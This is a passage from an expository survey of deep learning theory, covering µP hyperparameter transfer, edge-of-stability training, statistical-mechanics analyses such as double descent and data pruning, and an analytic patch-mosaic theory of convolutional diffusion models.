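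The standard recipe in common software libraries has no useful limit. At a fixed learning rate, the network's outputs grow without bound as it widens. Shrinking the learning rate in proportion to 1/width prevents this but leads to the kernel limit. Yang and Hu checked the calculation on networks with two hidden layers trained on CIFAR-10. The largest usable learning rate fell as 1/width under the standard recipe and stayed constant under µP.

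They also calculated the feature-learning limit exactly for Word2Vec, an early text-pretraining method that learns a list of numbers for each word. On a test of word analogies, the infinitely wide network did better than finite ones, which approached its score as they widened. In the kernel limit, where pretraining leaves the features unchanged, the lists were essentially random.

### Deriving the rules

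The µP rules follow from how a sum of n numbers of similar size grows with n. The total grows as √n if their signs are random, because they mostly cancel, and as n if their signs tend to agree. Initial weights are random, so their total contribution to a layer's output grows as √n. The total contribution of training updates grows as n, because gradient descent adjusts the weights according to their effect on the inputs that the layer receives.

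In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) combined these facts with the requirement that each update change every layer's output as much as possible without the change growing with width. If each unit in a hidden layer sums n inputs of size about 1, the random initial weights should be about 1/√n in size to keep the initial sum near 1. An update should change each weight by only about 1/n, because the n resulting changes to the sum add up.

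The learning rate that achieves this depends on the optimiser. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so a weight moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, however small its gradient. For a hidden layer, the Adam learning rate must therefore shrink as 1/n.

Suppose a learning rate of 0.001 works best at width 256. One step can then change a unit's sum by about 256 × 0.001 = 0.26, a modest change to a sum of about 1. At width 8,192, the same learning rate could change the sum by about 8.2, overwhelming its original value. Because the network is 32 times wider, µP divides the learning rate by 32, to about 0.00003, which brings the change back to 0.26.

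The input layer sums over a fixed number of inputs, so its learning rate stays the same as the width grows. The output layer sums over n features, so its learning rate shrinks as 1/n. Its initial weights must also be smaller than usual. The gradient reaches the features through these weights, so training soon aligns the features with them, and the products of weights and features add up instead of cancelling.

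| Layer | Size of initial weights | Adam learning rate | Tuned at width 256 | Used at width 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | constant | constant | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Hidden | 1/√n | 1/n | 0.001 | 0.00003 |
| Output | 1/n | 1/n | 0.001 | 0.00003 |

The standard recipe uses 1/√n for the initial output weights and one learning rate for all layers. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, need one more change, in how they compare tokens. They take the dot product of two lists of d numbers, and engineers usually divide the result by √d. This is right for unrelated lists, but training makes the lists related, so µP divides by d instead.

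### Tuning small and training large

If the rules make every layer learn comparably at every width, the best values of the remaining settings should converge as the network widens. An engineer could then tune a small model and copy its settings to a large one. None of the exponents is fitted, but the prediction needs one measured input, the best learning rate on the small model. The rules for plain gradient descent appeared in 2020, and the claim about copying settings appeared in 2022 alongside its tests.

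The most direct tests used networks small enough that many learning rates could be tried at every width. For fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues found that the best learning rate under the standard recipe changed about tenfold between widths 256 and 8,192. The best learning rate for the narrowest network made the widest one perform very badly or diverge. Under µP, the best learning rate at width 128 was still the best at 8,192.

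They then tested whether copying settings saves computing. On a translation task, the computing needed for 5 trials on the full model was enough for 64 trials on a model a quarter as wide. Settings copied from the narrower model gave a median score of 35.33 on a standard measure of translation quality, against 35.00 for direct tuning. Copying settings without µP made training diverge. For BERT-large, a language model with 350 million weights, settings copied from a model with 13 million weights gave a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned published recipe.

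The largest test used a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights and a width of 4,096. The settings came from 467 trials on a small model with a width of 256 and about 40 million weights. Together, the trials took about 7% as much computation as training the large model once. With the chosen settings, the large model reached a validation loss (loss on held-out text) of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings. On most of the tasks tested, the model with the chosen settings performed about as well as the original GPT-3 model with 13 billion weights.

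They reported several flaws in the comparison. The rerun mistakenly used an older way of encoding word positions. They trained the µP model in 32-bit arithmetic because it kept diverging in 16-bit, which the rerun used. The µP model also used a different schedule for lowering the learning rate, though they had chosen that schedule on the small model. Some of the gain may come from these differences. The experiment also could not test whether the copied learning rate was the best one at 6.7 billion weights, since that would have required many training runs at full size. It showed that the copied settings work well on a model too expensive to tune directly, but the evidence that they are close to the best comes from smaller models.

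The rules also work from large models to small ones. When a transformer of width 8,192 diverged halfway through training, Yang and colleagues converted its settings to width 256 and reproduced the failure there. In the small model, they traced the failure to the scores that compare tokens, which had blown up, and they later confirmed the same cause in the large model.

Some settings, such as weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units to prevent overfitting), do not transfer. Their best values depend on the amount of data as well as the model's size, and µP does not take the data into account.

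### Making networks deeper

The 2020 theory covers only width, but engineers also make models deeper. Most modern networks are residual, meaning that they consist of blocks that each add their output to a running total passed through the network. With L blocks, the random initial outputs add up to about √L, so dividing each block's output by √L keeps the total steady. Bordelon and colleagues (2023) and *Tensor Programs VI* (Yang and colleagues, 2023) showed that this scaling gives an infinite-depth limit in which features still change. The changes made by training add up in proportion to L, so each block's change must be of order 1/L. Under Adam, dividing the block outputs by √L provides one factor of 1/√L, and dividing the learning rate by √L provides the other. Going from 4 blocks to 64 therefore means dividing both the block outputs and the learning rate by a further factor of 4.

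This works when each block has one layer. Transformer blocks have several, and the small learning rate leaves their internal features almost unchanged, so each block trains lazily even though the network as a whole does not. *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer* (Noci, Meterez and colleagues, 2024) found that the best learning rate no longer transferred across depth in image classifiers with two or more layers per block.

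Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, solved the problem with CompleteP, a recipe that divides each block's output by L instead of √L. Each block's own features can then change substantially without the total change growing with depth, and the learning rate does not need to shrink. CompleteP made training 12–34% more compute-efficient than the previous best recipe. It also widened the range of network shapes, from shallow and wide to deep and narrow, that use compute efficiently.

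Tests from 2026 are consistent with the theory about where µP stops working. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) tuned a learning rate on a 12-layer model with small CIFAR images, then used it unchanged in larger models trained on ImageNet. The results matched those of a rival scheme on three models of about the same depth but fell behind on a much deeper one, apparently because the steps were too large for its deepest stage. The test is fairly demanding because the dataset changed along with the model size, and the original experiments gave no guarantee that a learning rate would transfer between datasets.

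Language-model developers use the method extensively in ordinary transformers, according to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026). Researchers have also tried it on mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. According to research reviewed in the same paper, the transfer works mainly in the early stages of training unless engineers also adjust the weight decay. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) gives µP rules for mixture-of-experts models with a fixed number of sub-networks, and combines them with a cube-root rule for the length of the run. An engineer can then calculate the peak learning rate for a new width and run length without further tuning, which is valuable for the largest models because companies can usually afford to train them only once.

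### Whether anyone needed the theory

Simon and colleagues list hyperparameter transfer among the practical successes of deep learning theory. (Hyperparameters are the settings, such as the learning rate, that an engineer chooses before training.) A sceptic can reply that the theory was unnecessary. The proofs rely on Tensor Programs, a technique that Yang developed over several long papers and that tracks the statistical distribution of every quantity in a network throughout training, but the derivation above needed only the two facts about sums. Yang and colleagues themselves used this kind of informal reasoning to derive the rules for Adam, the ones language-model developers use, and left the proof for a later paper.

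Engineers had also found part of the answer by trial and error. GPT-3's developers, who used Adam, lowered the learning rate as their models grew. Google trained its T5 models with a different optimiser, Adafactor, and the same settings worked from 220 million weights to 11 billion. Yang and colleagues later explained this in part by showing that Adafactor's updates already shrink with width, although as 1/√n instead of 1/n.

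The sceptic is right that the exponents come mostly from the simple argument, but that argument is still a derivation, and it gives more than fitting a trend to the best learning rates of past models would. Yang and colleagues tuned the learning rate of a standard transformer of width 8,192 directly, and it still did worse than a µP transformer of the same width. The hidden layers needed a learning rate so low that the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the input, hardly learned. No single learning rate could have solved this. An engineer fitting trends would have had to guess that different layers need different powers of the width, and then find those powers by experiment. The theorems also give a reason to think that no other recipe will do as well, since in any other feature-learning recipe some layers stop learning as the network widens.

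### Why it works at ordinary widths

A harder objection to answer is that the theory describes what happens as width goes to infinity, while engineers tune at a width of 256. A model that narrow has a much higher loss than wider models, so it is far from the limit, yet its best learning rate has already stopped changing with width. Yang and colleagues called this a theoretical puzzle and left it open.

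Noci and colleagues found that as width grows, the sharpness, which is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction, settles as early as the best learning rate does. They trained convolutional networks of several widths on CIFAR-10 and compared them with one of width 4,096, which stood in for the infinite limit. The gaps in loss and in the kernel's largest eigenvalue widened during training, while the sharpness stayed nearly the same at all widths. Under the scaling that leads to the kernel limit, sharpness fell with width and the best learning rate did not transfer. They also proved that in a two-layer network without nonlinear functions, width affects only the random starting point under µP, not the equations of training.

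This is a correlation, supported by a theorem about a much simpler network. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, showed that the existing theory does not predict how quickly the best settings converge, and worked out how quickly they must converge for tuning small models to save computing. If the loss rises like a parabola around the best learning rate, missing the best value by b raises the loss by about b². Let a be the gap in loss between a network of width n and an infinitely wide one. Then b must shrink faster than √a as n grows.

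µP does not guarantee this. Ghosh and colleagues proved that it holds for a simple model with random fixed features. It failed in their test of a two-layer network under µP, which had to learn whether a point in 64 dimensions lay inside or outside a ball. In another artificial task, the learning rate that was best up to width 8,192 became clearly wrong beyond it.

In a small language model trained with Adam, by contrast, the transfer was almost perfect. The learning rate tuned at width 128 was essentially the best at every width up to 2,048, although the loss kept improving with width. Ghosh and colleagues traced most of the fall in loss to a few directions in each layer's weights, and progress in those directions was nearly identical at all widths. The remaining directions accounted for the gains from extra width but depended only weakly on the learning rate. They conjecture that the few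 dominant directions fix the best learning rate, which would explain why it stops changing at such small widths. With Muon, a newer optimiser that spreads each update over many directions, the dominant directions mattered less and the transfer was noticeably worse. The evidence is qualitative, as they say, but the Muon result is encouraging because it fits the conjecture.

### Training at the edge of stability

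In the µP networks of Noci and colleagues, sharpness rose to about 2 divided by the learning rate and stayed near there. The one-weight network in the first section becomes unstable at this value. Classical theory implies that sharpness should stay below it or training should diverge.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, studied gradient descent that uses all the training data at every step. They found that sharpness rises until it reaches 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and the weights then start to oscillate along the sharpest direction. The loss jumps, but the sharpness soon drops below 2/η and the oscillations die down. This cycle repeats for the rest of training, while the loss falls over the long run. When they lowered the learning rate partway through, the sharpness immediately began to climb to the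 new, higher threshold.

Other groups had seen parts of this since 2018, but nobody could explain it. Simon and colleagues class it as a simple empirical law, like Kepler's and Boyle's. It also weakens sharpness as an explanation of hyperparameter transfer, because if sharpness adapts to whatever learning rate an engineer picks, its value alone cannot identify the best one.

The explanation came from Damian and colleagues in 2023, and a loss with two weights, x and s, is enough to show how it works:

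L = ½sx² − cs

The curvature in the x direction is s. The second term, with c a small positive constant, lowers the loss as s grows, so gradient descent keeps raising s, just as sharpness tends to rise in real networks. Once s passes 2/η, x flips sign at every step and grows. But the gradient in the s direction is ½x² − c, so when x² exceeds 2c, gradient descent lowers s again. With c = 0.02, the swings in x average about 0.2, and s hovers around 2/η. Classical analysis approximates the loss with terms up to second order, so it omits the effect of x on the curvature, which is a third-order term.

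Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, used this mechanism to calculate the path of the weights with the swings averaged out. When one direction is unstable, the path follows

dw/dt = −η [∇L(w) + ½σ² ∇S(w)]

Here S is the sharpness and σ² is the average squared size of the swings. While the sharpness is at the threshold, σ² must be just large enough to keep it there, which gives σ² = −2(∇L·∇S)/|∇S|². In the two-weight example, σ² is 2c. They call the resulting path a central flow and derive similar flows for RMSProp, a close relative of Adam.

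The hovering was therefore observed first, and the third-order mechanism was proposed afterwards to explain it. The equation for the averaged path is derived and has no constants that could be adjusted to fit a loss curve. Cohen and colleagues published it together with its tests, so it is unclear whether the calculation or the experiments came first, but the tests were demanding. The flows closely matched the smoothed loss curves of several practical architectures over long stretches of training. The flows also showed that RMSProp steers towards regions of lower curvature, where it can take larger steps.

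The derivation is informal, and the tests used small networks and the full training set at each step, whereas engineers train on small random batches. The flow's predictions also become less accurate at large learning rates. Nobody has yet explained why sharpness rises, so that tendency has to be computed from the network itself. Solving the equation requires calculating the network's gradients and sharpness all along the path, which takes more computing than the training run it predicts.

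## Statistical mechanics: the average behaviour of learning systems

The central-flow calculation follows every weight in the network, but the physicists who began studying learning in the 1980s did not try to follow individual weights. Statistical mechanics explains the pressure of a gas without tracking any molecule, and they expected the performance of a large network to depend just as little on the details of its weights. Their method gives exact formulas for test error in simple networks, including one for double descent.

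### Teachers, students and overlaps

Elizabeth Gardner asked how many random patterns a perceptron can memorise. A perceptron is a single unit that outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs. Gardner calculated the volume of all the weight settings that give the right answer on every pattern, rather than analysing a particular training method. Each new pattern reduces this volume, and for a large perceptron with N weights it shrinks to zero at about 2N patterns. *The space of interactions in neural networks* (1989) explains the analogy with physics, in which the number of errors corresponds to energy and the number of networks that make that many errors corresponds to entropy.

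The difficult step is averaging over the random patterns. A few unusual sets of patterns leave far more volume than the rest, so they dominate the simple average, called the annealed average. Describing the typical case requires averaging the logarithm of the volume instead, which is called the quenched average. Physicists usually calculate it with the replica method, a technique from the theory of disordered magnets whose steps are not all rigorous.

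Random patterns contain no rule, so memorising them is no help with new inputs. To study generalisation, theorists add a second network, the teacher, whose fixed weights supply the correct answers. The student trains on random inputs labelled with those answers. If both networks are perceptrons, they disagree only on inputs that fall between their two decision boundaries. For inputs spread evenly in all directions, this gives

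test error = θ/π

where θ is the angle between the two lists of weights. A student 18° away from its teacher gets 10% of new inputs wrong, whether it has a thousand weights or a million.

To calculate the angle, theorists let the number of weights N and the number of examples P grow together, with the ratio α = P/N fixed. In this limit, differences between random datasets average out. Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung, in *Learning from examples in large neural networks*, found that the error eventually falls as 1/α when the weights can vary continuously, so doubling the data halves the error. When the weights can take only discrete values, the error can drop abruptly to zero at a certain amount of data. This drop is a phase transition, and some theories of grokking describe grokking as one too. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, extended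 the analysis to rules that the student cannot reproduce exactly. They treated training as a noisy process whose temperature sets how likely the student is to end up with a worse fit.

Describing a network with several hidden units takes more than one angle. Saad and Solla's *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* analyses a student that adds up the outputs of its hidden units and learns from one new example at a time. It tracks the overlaps, or dot products, between the weights of each student unit and each teacher unit, and among the student's own units. Physicists call such summary quantities order parameters. If the student and teacher each have three hidden units and a million inputs, the student has three million weights, but 15 overlaps determine its test error. When the number of inputs is very large, these overlaps follow a closed set of equations.

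In that three-unit case, the error drops quickly and then levels off at about 0.02. On this plateau, every student unit is the same blend of the three teacher units, with an overlap of about 0.26 with each. This state is unstable, so tiny differences left over from the random starting weights grow until each student unit matches a different teacher unit, and the error then falls to zero. At low learning rates, the length of the plateau is inversely proportional to the learning rate. The equations show when the units specialise, but which teacher unit each student unit matches depends on the random starting weights.

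Specialisation can also depend on the amount of data. In *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines*, Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr (1998) analysed a student with two hidden units trained at high temperature on a fixed dataset, and found that its units specialise only when the dataset exceeds a critical size.

### A formula for double descent

Linear regression is simple enough for the whole calculation to fit in two lines. The teacher multiplies p input numbers by fixed weights, adds up the results and adds some noise. The student fits p weights to n examples with no ridge penalty. If p is larger than n, many settings of the weights fit the examples exactly, and gradient descent that starts from zero finds the one with the smallest weights. Let γ = p/n be the number of parameters per example. For uncorrelated inputs, Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional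 Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, give the excess error, the average squared gap between the student's answer and the teacher's noise-free answer, as

σ²γ/(1 − γ) when γ < 1

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) when γ > 1

Here r² is the size of the signal (the sum of the teacher's squared weights) and σ² is the variance of the noise. The table uses r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25. A student that always outputs zero would have an excess error of 1.

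| Parameters per example (γ) | Error from missing signal | Error from fitting noise | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 2.50 | 2.59 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

At γ = 1 the formula gives an infinite error. Only one setting of the weights fits the examples, and it has to fit their noise too. Some combinations of inputs hardly vary in the training data, so the student needs very large weights on them to fit the noise. Beyond the peak, the student can spread the fit over more weights and keep each one small, which reduces the error from noise. But n examples span only n of the p directions in the input space, so the student misses a growing share of the signal.

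The peak therefore depends on fitting the noise completely, which a ridge penalty prevents. With the best penalty, the excess error at γ = 1 is about 0.39.

This version of the model does not explain why engineers prefer very large networks. Beyond the peak, the error is lowest at γ = 2, where it is three times the error at γ = 0.5, and then climbs towards 1. Hastie and colleagues got a curve more like that of a deep network by changing the data so that the inputs are many noisy measurements of a few hidden quantities that determine the answer. In this latent-space model, each additional input adds information about those quantities, and the error can keep falling beyond the peak as the model grows.

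### Whether physicists predicted it

Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, trace the peak in error to 1989, when Vallet and colleagues saw it in experiments with linear classifiers on artificial data. In 1990 Opper and colleagues proved that in certain settings the error falls on either side of the point where the numbers of examples and parameters are equal. Duin found similar curves on real data in 2000, and Spigler and colleagues reported a closely related transition in neural networks in 2018. Around the same time, Belkin and colleagues found the double descent curve in two-layer networks and random forests and named it in a paper published in a journal in 2019. Loog and colleagues wrote their letter to correct that paper's claim that the effect had gone unnoticed. According to the review *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), later experimenters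 also found peaks as training continues.

Double descent was rediscovered in deep networks rather than predicted for them. The 1990 derivation came a year after the first experiment and dealt with linear classifiers. Because the result depends only on the ratio of examples to parameters, someone could have concluded that enlarging a model past the peak would reduce its error. Loog and colleagues cite no one who drew that conclusion for multilayer networks before experiments revealed the effect. The closest candidate is Advani and Saxe's 2017 analysis of linear regression, but Hastie and colleagues describe it as reproducing behaviour already observed in neural networks.

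The derivation still deserves credit by Worrall's standard because it has no adjustable quantities. It also gives different results for different training methods. Opper and colleagues found no peak for a perceptron that separates the two classes by the widest possible margin. Years later, Duin and a co-author published experiments that showed no peak for the support vector machine, a closely related method.

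Double descent curves may not all have the same cause. *Evaluating Double Descent in Machine Learning* (2025), a study of tree-based models that predict drug resistance from tuberculosis genomes, attributes the shape to plotting two separate kinds of complexity along a single axis.

### Deep linear networks learn strong patterns first

The regression student has one layer of weights. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training equations for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear functions. Such a network can compute only what a single layer can, but its training is nonlinear because the gradient for each layer depends on the weights in the others.

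They split the task into independent patterns, each linking one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs with a strength s. In a network with one hidden layer, the strength u that the network has learned for a pattern is a product of weights from the two layers. If the weights start small and balanced, u follows

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. Growth is slow while u is tiny, then accelerates, and levels off as u approaches s. The time it takes is roughly proportional to 1/s. Take two patterns with strengths 4 and 1, both starting at u = 0.001. The network has learned half of the strong pattern at t ≈ 1.04, when it has learned less than 1% of the weak one, and it reaches the halfway point of the weak one at t ≈ 3.45. The loss therefore falls in steps with plateaus between them. In the kernel limit, by contrast, every component of the error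 starts shrinking immediately, though at different rates.

The formula was a reasonable approximation for linear networks that started from small random weights. It also roughly matched the behaviour of a nonlinear network trained on an artificial set of 32 items arranged like a family tree, although Saxe and colleagues warned that the match probably depends on the task. The 2023 review *Neural networks* describes how researchers later used the same equations to explain why infants learn broad categories before narrow ones. The theory explained plateaus and sudden improvements that researchers had already seen in training.

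It also gave a less expected result about depth. If the starting weights carry each pattern through the layers without mixing it with others, the number of training steps should level off as layers are added, and the best learning rate should fall as 1/depth. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks of 3 to 100 layers on MNIST and found both. Training slowed with depth when they used the usual random starting weights, which mix the patterns, but not when they used random orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every signal they multiply. They predicted that the advantage of good starting weights would also grow with depth in nonlinear networks.

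### Choosing which data to keep

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, used a perceptron teacher and student to predict what happens when engineers discard part of their training data. With randomly chosen examples, the error falls as 1/α, and each new example helps less than the one before because the student already classifies most new examples correctly. The most informative examples lie close to the teacher's decision boundary. Engineers don't know where that boundary is, but they can train a student briefly, rank the examples by distance from its boundary, keep the closest (hardest) ones and train a new student on those alone.

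Using the replica method to calculate the final error, Sorscher and colleagues found that keeping the hard examples helps if the original dataset is large but hurts if it is small, in which case the easy examples are more useful. If the engineer keeps a fixed fraction of the examples, the error eventually returns to the 1/α law. But if the engineer keeps a smaller and smaller fraction as the original dataset grows, the error can fall at least exponentially with the number of examples kept.

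The exponential result requires a perfect ranking. If the rough student's weights are 10° away from the teacher's and data is plentiful, keeping less than 24% of the data has no benefit. At 20°, the limit is 46%. In both cases the error eventually returns to a power law.

"Beyond neural scaling laws" tested its predictions on residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet. As the theory predicted, the best pruning strategy on CIFAR-10 switched from keeping easy examples to keeping hard ones as the dataset grew. Earlier experimenters had missed this, probably because they started with large datasets. On all three datasets, error fell faster than a power law when larger datasets were pruned more aggressively. This is some of the best evidence for the statistical mechanics approach, because the theory contained no information about residual networks or photographs, and its prediction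 about small datasets contradicted the usual practice of keeping the hardest examples. As with most of the kernel papers, though, the theory and its tests appeared together. The prediction was also only qualitative, giving the shapes of the curves but not the networks' error rates.

The practical gains were smaller than the word "exponential" suggests. On ImageNet, most ranking methods worked poorly, and the best could discard only about 20% of the images without losing accuracy. Pruning worked much better for fine-tuning, where an image model pretrained on a larger dataset did as well with 10% of CIFAR-10 as with all of it.

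*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) later found that methods that score and rank examples generally fail when engineers keep 30% of the data or less, and so cannot beat power-law scaling. The theory predicts this for an imperfect ranking, but its exponential law depends on a ranking that no one has found for large datasets.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

Theorists have also applied the method to in-context learning, a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in its input without changing its weights. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2024) reduces this to a regression problem. Each prompt contains pairs of inputs and answers that follow a hidden linear rule, then a new input whose answer the model must predict. The model is a simplified version of attention, the part of a transformer that compares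 tokens. It multiplies each input in the prompt by its answer and averages the results to get a rough estimate of the hidden rule. It then corrects this estimate with a learned matrix.

If the inputs have d numbers, this matrix has about d² entries. The theory implies that the number of training prompts needed should grow as d², while the length of each prompt and the number of distinct training tasks should grow in proportion to d. With no penalty, the error peaks when the number of training prompts equals d². For very long prompts and unlimited distinct tasks, the formula for the error is the same as the one for linear regression (plus the noise that no model can predict), with γ equal to d² divided by the number of training prompts. When there are fewer than about d training tasks, the model does much better on tasks it has seen than on new ones, but this gap closes quickly once the number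 of tasks passes that point.

Lu and colleagues then trained transformers with nonlinear attention on inputs of d = 20, 40 and 80 numbers. The peak appeared in all of them, and the number of training prompts at which it occurred grew as d to a power between 1.66 and 2.13, depending on the architecture. The models with two and three full transformer blocks came closest to the predicted power of 2, at 2.13 and 2.08. The model with only an attention layer was furthest from it, at 1.66. The transition in the number of tasks also appeared, at somewhat fewer tasks than the linear theory predicts.

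Raventós and colleagues had already found the transition in transformers in 2023, and Lu and colleagues set out to explain it. The d² rule is more clearly a prediction, because Lu and colleagues derived the exponent and then measured it on networks the derivation does not cover. They doubt that the peak would appear in a large language model, because such models see most of their training text only once.

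Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Landau theory of quenched criticality in linear in-context learning*, described the same peak as a phase transition. Physicists use Landau theory to describe magnets near the temperature where they lose their magnetism, by tracking how a single order parameter changes with conditions. Here the order parameter is an effective ridge penalty, which can be positive even without an explicit penalty, because too few training prompts leave some directions in the weights undetermined. The number of prompts divided by d² acts as the temperature, and the explicit penalty acts as a magnetic field. With no explicit penalty, the order parameter falls linearly to zero as this ratio approaches its threshold. At the threshold, the order parameter grows as the square root of the explicit penalty.

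These exponents already follow from the test-error formula in the kernel section. With p equal eigenvalues of size 1 and no penalty, the constant κ is p/n − 1, which also falls linearly to zero as n approaches p. The theory of Kim and colleagues adds that the divergence must come from differences between the weights that different random training sets produce, because an annealed calculation of the same model has no peak. They checked the theory against numerical solutions of the linear model but not against transformers.

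### Learned features and realistic data

Linear models can show how several layers learn together, but not how a network builds nonlinear features, which much recent work tries to explain. In one common setup, the correct output depends on only a few directions in the input, which the network has to find. Theorists have proved that nonlinear networks can do this with fewer examples than kernel methods, because training turns their first-layer weights towards the useful directions. Simon and colleagues also point to several 2025 papers that give exact errors, training dynamics and scaling laws for two-layer networks whose units square their inputs. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) extends the solutions for deep linear networks to networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, by describing the ReLU networks in terms of linear modules. Each of these models covers a separate part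 of nonlinear learning, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no framework unites them.

Critics object that nearly all these calculations assume Gaussian inputs and labels generated by an artificial teacher. Photographs and text have edges, objects, grammar and rare exceptions, and much of what a deep network learns presumably depends on this structure. A theory that replaces the data with random noise of the right scale may predict the average error correctly while leaving that structure out.

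Theorists defend the assumption of Gaussian data with a principle called universality, which holds that replacing the real features with Gaussian ones of the same covariance often leaves the test error unchanged. Hastie and colleagues proved a case of this for inputs that had passed through a layer of random nonlinear units. *Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model* (2020) analyses inputs that vary in only a few underlying ways, as photographs probably do, and finds the double descent peak with several loss functions. Karkada and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they tested the Gaussian assumption on photographs, using learning curves calculated from the covariance of real pixels.

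All of this evidence concerns models whose features stay fixed. Hastie and colleagues warn that learning the features could significantly change the behaviour of a model that fits its training data exactly. The theory of diffusion models in the next section addresses the objection more directly by starting from the actual training images.

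## Image generators whose individual outputs a theory predicted

One recent theory of image generators uses the training images to calculate, pixel by pixel, the picture a trained network will produce from a given random input. The networks are small and the calculation needs some measurements of them, but few theories of deep learning have predicted behaviour in this much detail.

### Making images by removing noise

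Many image generators are diffusion models. During training, the computer adds random noise to an image and the network estimates the original. The loss is the squared difference between the estimate and the original. Training covers every level of noise, from a faint grain to noise that hides the image completely. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise, uses the network to estimate the clean image, moves a small step towards that estimate, and repeats this as the noise level falls.

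In the deterministic version of this procedure, the starting noise determines the final image, so a theorist can give the same noise to a formula and a trained network and compare the two images. This comparison makes sense only because the image depends little on which network is used. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) notes that independently trained diffusion models often turn the same noise into nearly the same image, even when they were trained on separate parts of a dataset.

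### Why a perfect network would only copy

The best estimate under squared error is the average of all possible originals, weighted by how probable each one is. With a finite training set, the possible originals are the training images φ₁, φ₂ and so on. If y is the noisy image and σ is the size of the noise relative to the image, the best estimate is

Σᵢ wᵢφᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−|y − φᵢ|²/2σ²)

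When σ is large, many training images have similar weights and the estimate is blurry. As σ shrinks, the nearest training image takes nearly all the weight, and each step towards it raises its weight further, so the process ends at an exact copy of a training image. A network with the lowest possible training loss would therefore only reproduce training images, but real diffusion models make new ones.

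### A mosaic of patches

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, looked for restrictions that keep networks from reaching this optimum. They picked two properties of convolutional networks, locality and equivariance. Locality means that each output pixel depends only on a patch of nearby input pixels. Equivariance means that the network treats all positions alike, because it applies the same filters everywhere.

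They then derived the best denoiser with both properties. It has the same form as before, but each pixel has its own set of weights. For each pixel, the formula compares the surrounding noisy patch with every patch of that size in the training set, then averages the training patches' central pixels, weighted by the patches' similarity to the noisy one.

Suppose the training set is one black image (every pixel −1) and one white image (every pixel +1), each 32 pixels square, and the noise has standard deviation σ = 2. If the noisy pixels average 0.2 over the whole image, the odds that the original was white are about e¹⁰² to 1, so the unrestricted denoiser's output is almost exactly white. If the denoiser can use only a 3×3 patch to estimate each pixel, a patch with the same average gives odds of about 2.5 to 1. Other patches may favour black, and distant regions become black or white independently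 of each other.

Kamb and Ganguli proved that if the process converges, each pixel ends up equal to the central pixel of the training patch that best matches its surroundings. They call the resulting images patch mosaics. In the black-and-white example, the possible results are all the patterns in which every pixel has the majority colour of its own 3×3 patch. The number of new images that can be generated from the two training images therefore grows exponentially with image size.

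### Comparing the pictures

They tested the formula on two convolutional architectures, an eight-layer residual network and a U-Net, which shrinks the image in stages and then enlarges it again. The networks were trained on small images of MNIST digits, FashionMNIST clothes, CIFAR-10 photographs and CelebA faces. For each network, they generated pictures from 100 random noise inputs and measured how closely the formula's pictures matched them using r², which is 1 for a perfect match. The table gives the median r² for the patch formula and for the unrestricted formula, which copies training images.

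| Training images | Residual network, patch formula | Residual network, copying formula | U-Net, patch formula | U-Net, copying formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

The formula also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. In the last stages of generation the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so each part of a garment forms without information about how many legs the garment already has.

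The theory does not determine the patch size, so Kamb and Ganguli fitted it to each trained network. At every noise level, they compared the network's estimate with the formula's estimates for a range of patch sizes and kept the size that matched best. The sizes shrank to 3×3 by the end. Because the formula takes 20 steps, they fitted about 20 whole numbers per network and used them for all its images. That is very little information compared with 100 pictures, but it comes from the network they were predicting.

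They also dropped equivariance for the CelebA U-Net, which raised the match from 0.85 to 0.90. The scores in the table come from networks that took 150 steps to make each image. With 20 steps, the U-Net's score on CIFAR-10 was 0.82 instead of 0.90, and they had no theoretical explanation for the difference.

Many diffusion models also contain self-attention layers, which let distant parts of the image affect one another and so violate the locality assumption. Kamb and Ganguli applied the formula to a publicly available U-Net with self-attention, pretrained on CIFAR-10. This was a cleaner test than the others because they reused the patch sizes from their residual network and fitted nothing to the new one. The median r² fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the copying formula. In the largest group of pictures, the network's output resembled the formula's patch mosaic with a recognisable object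 carved out of it.

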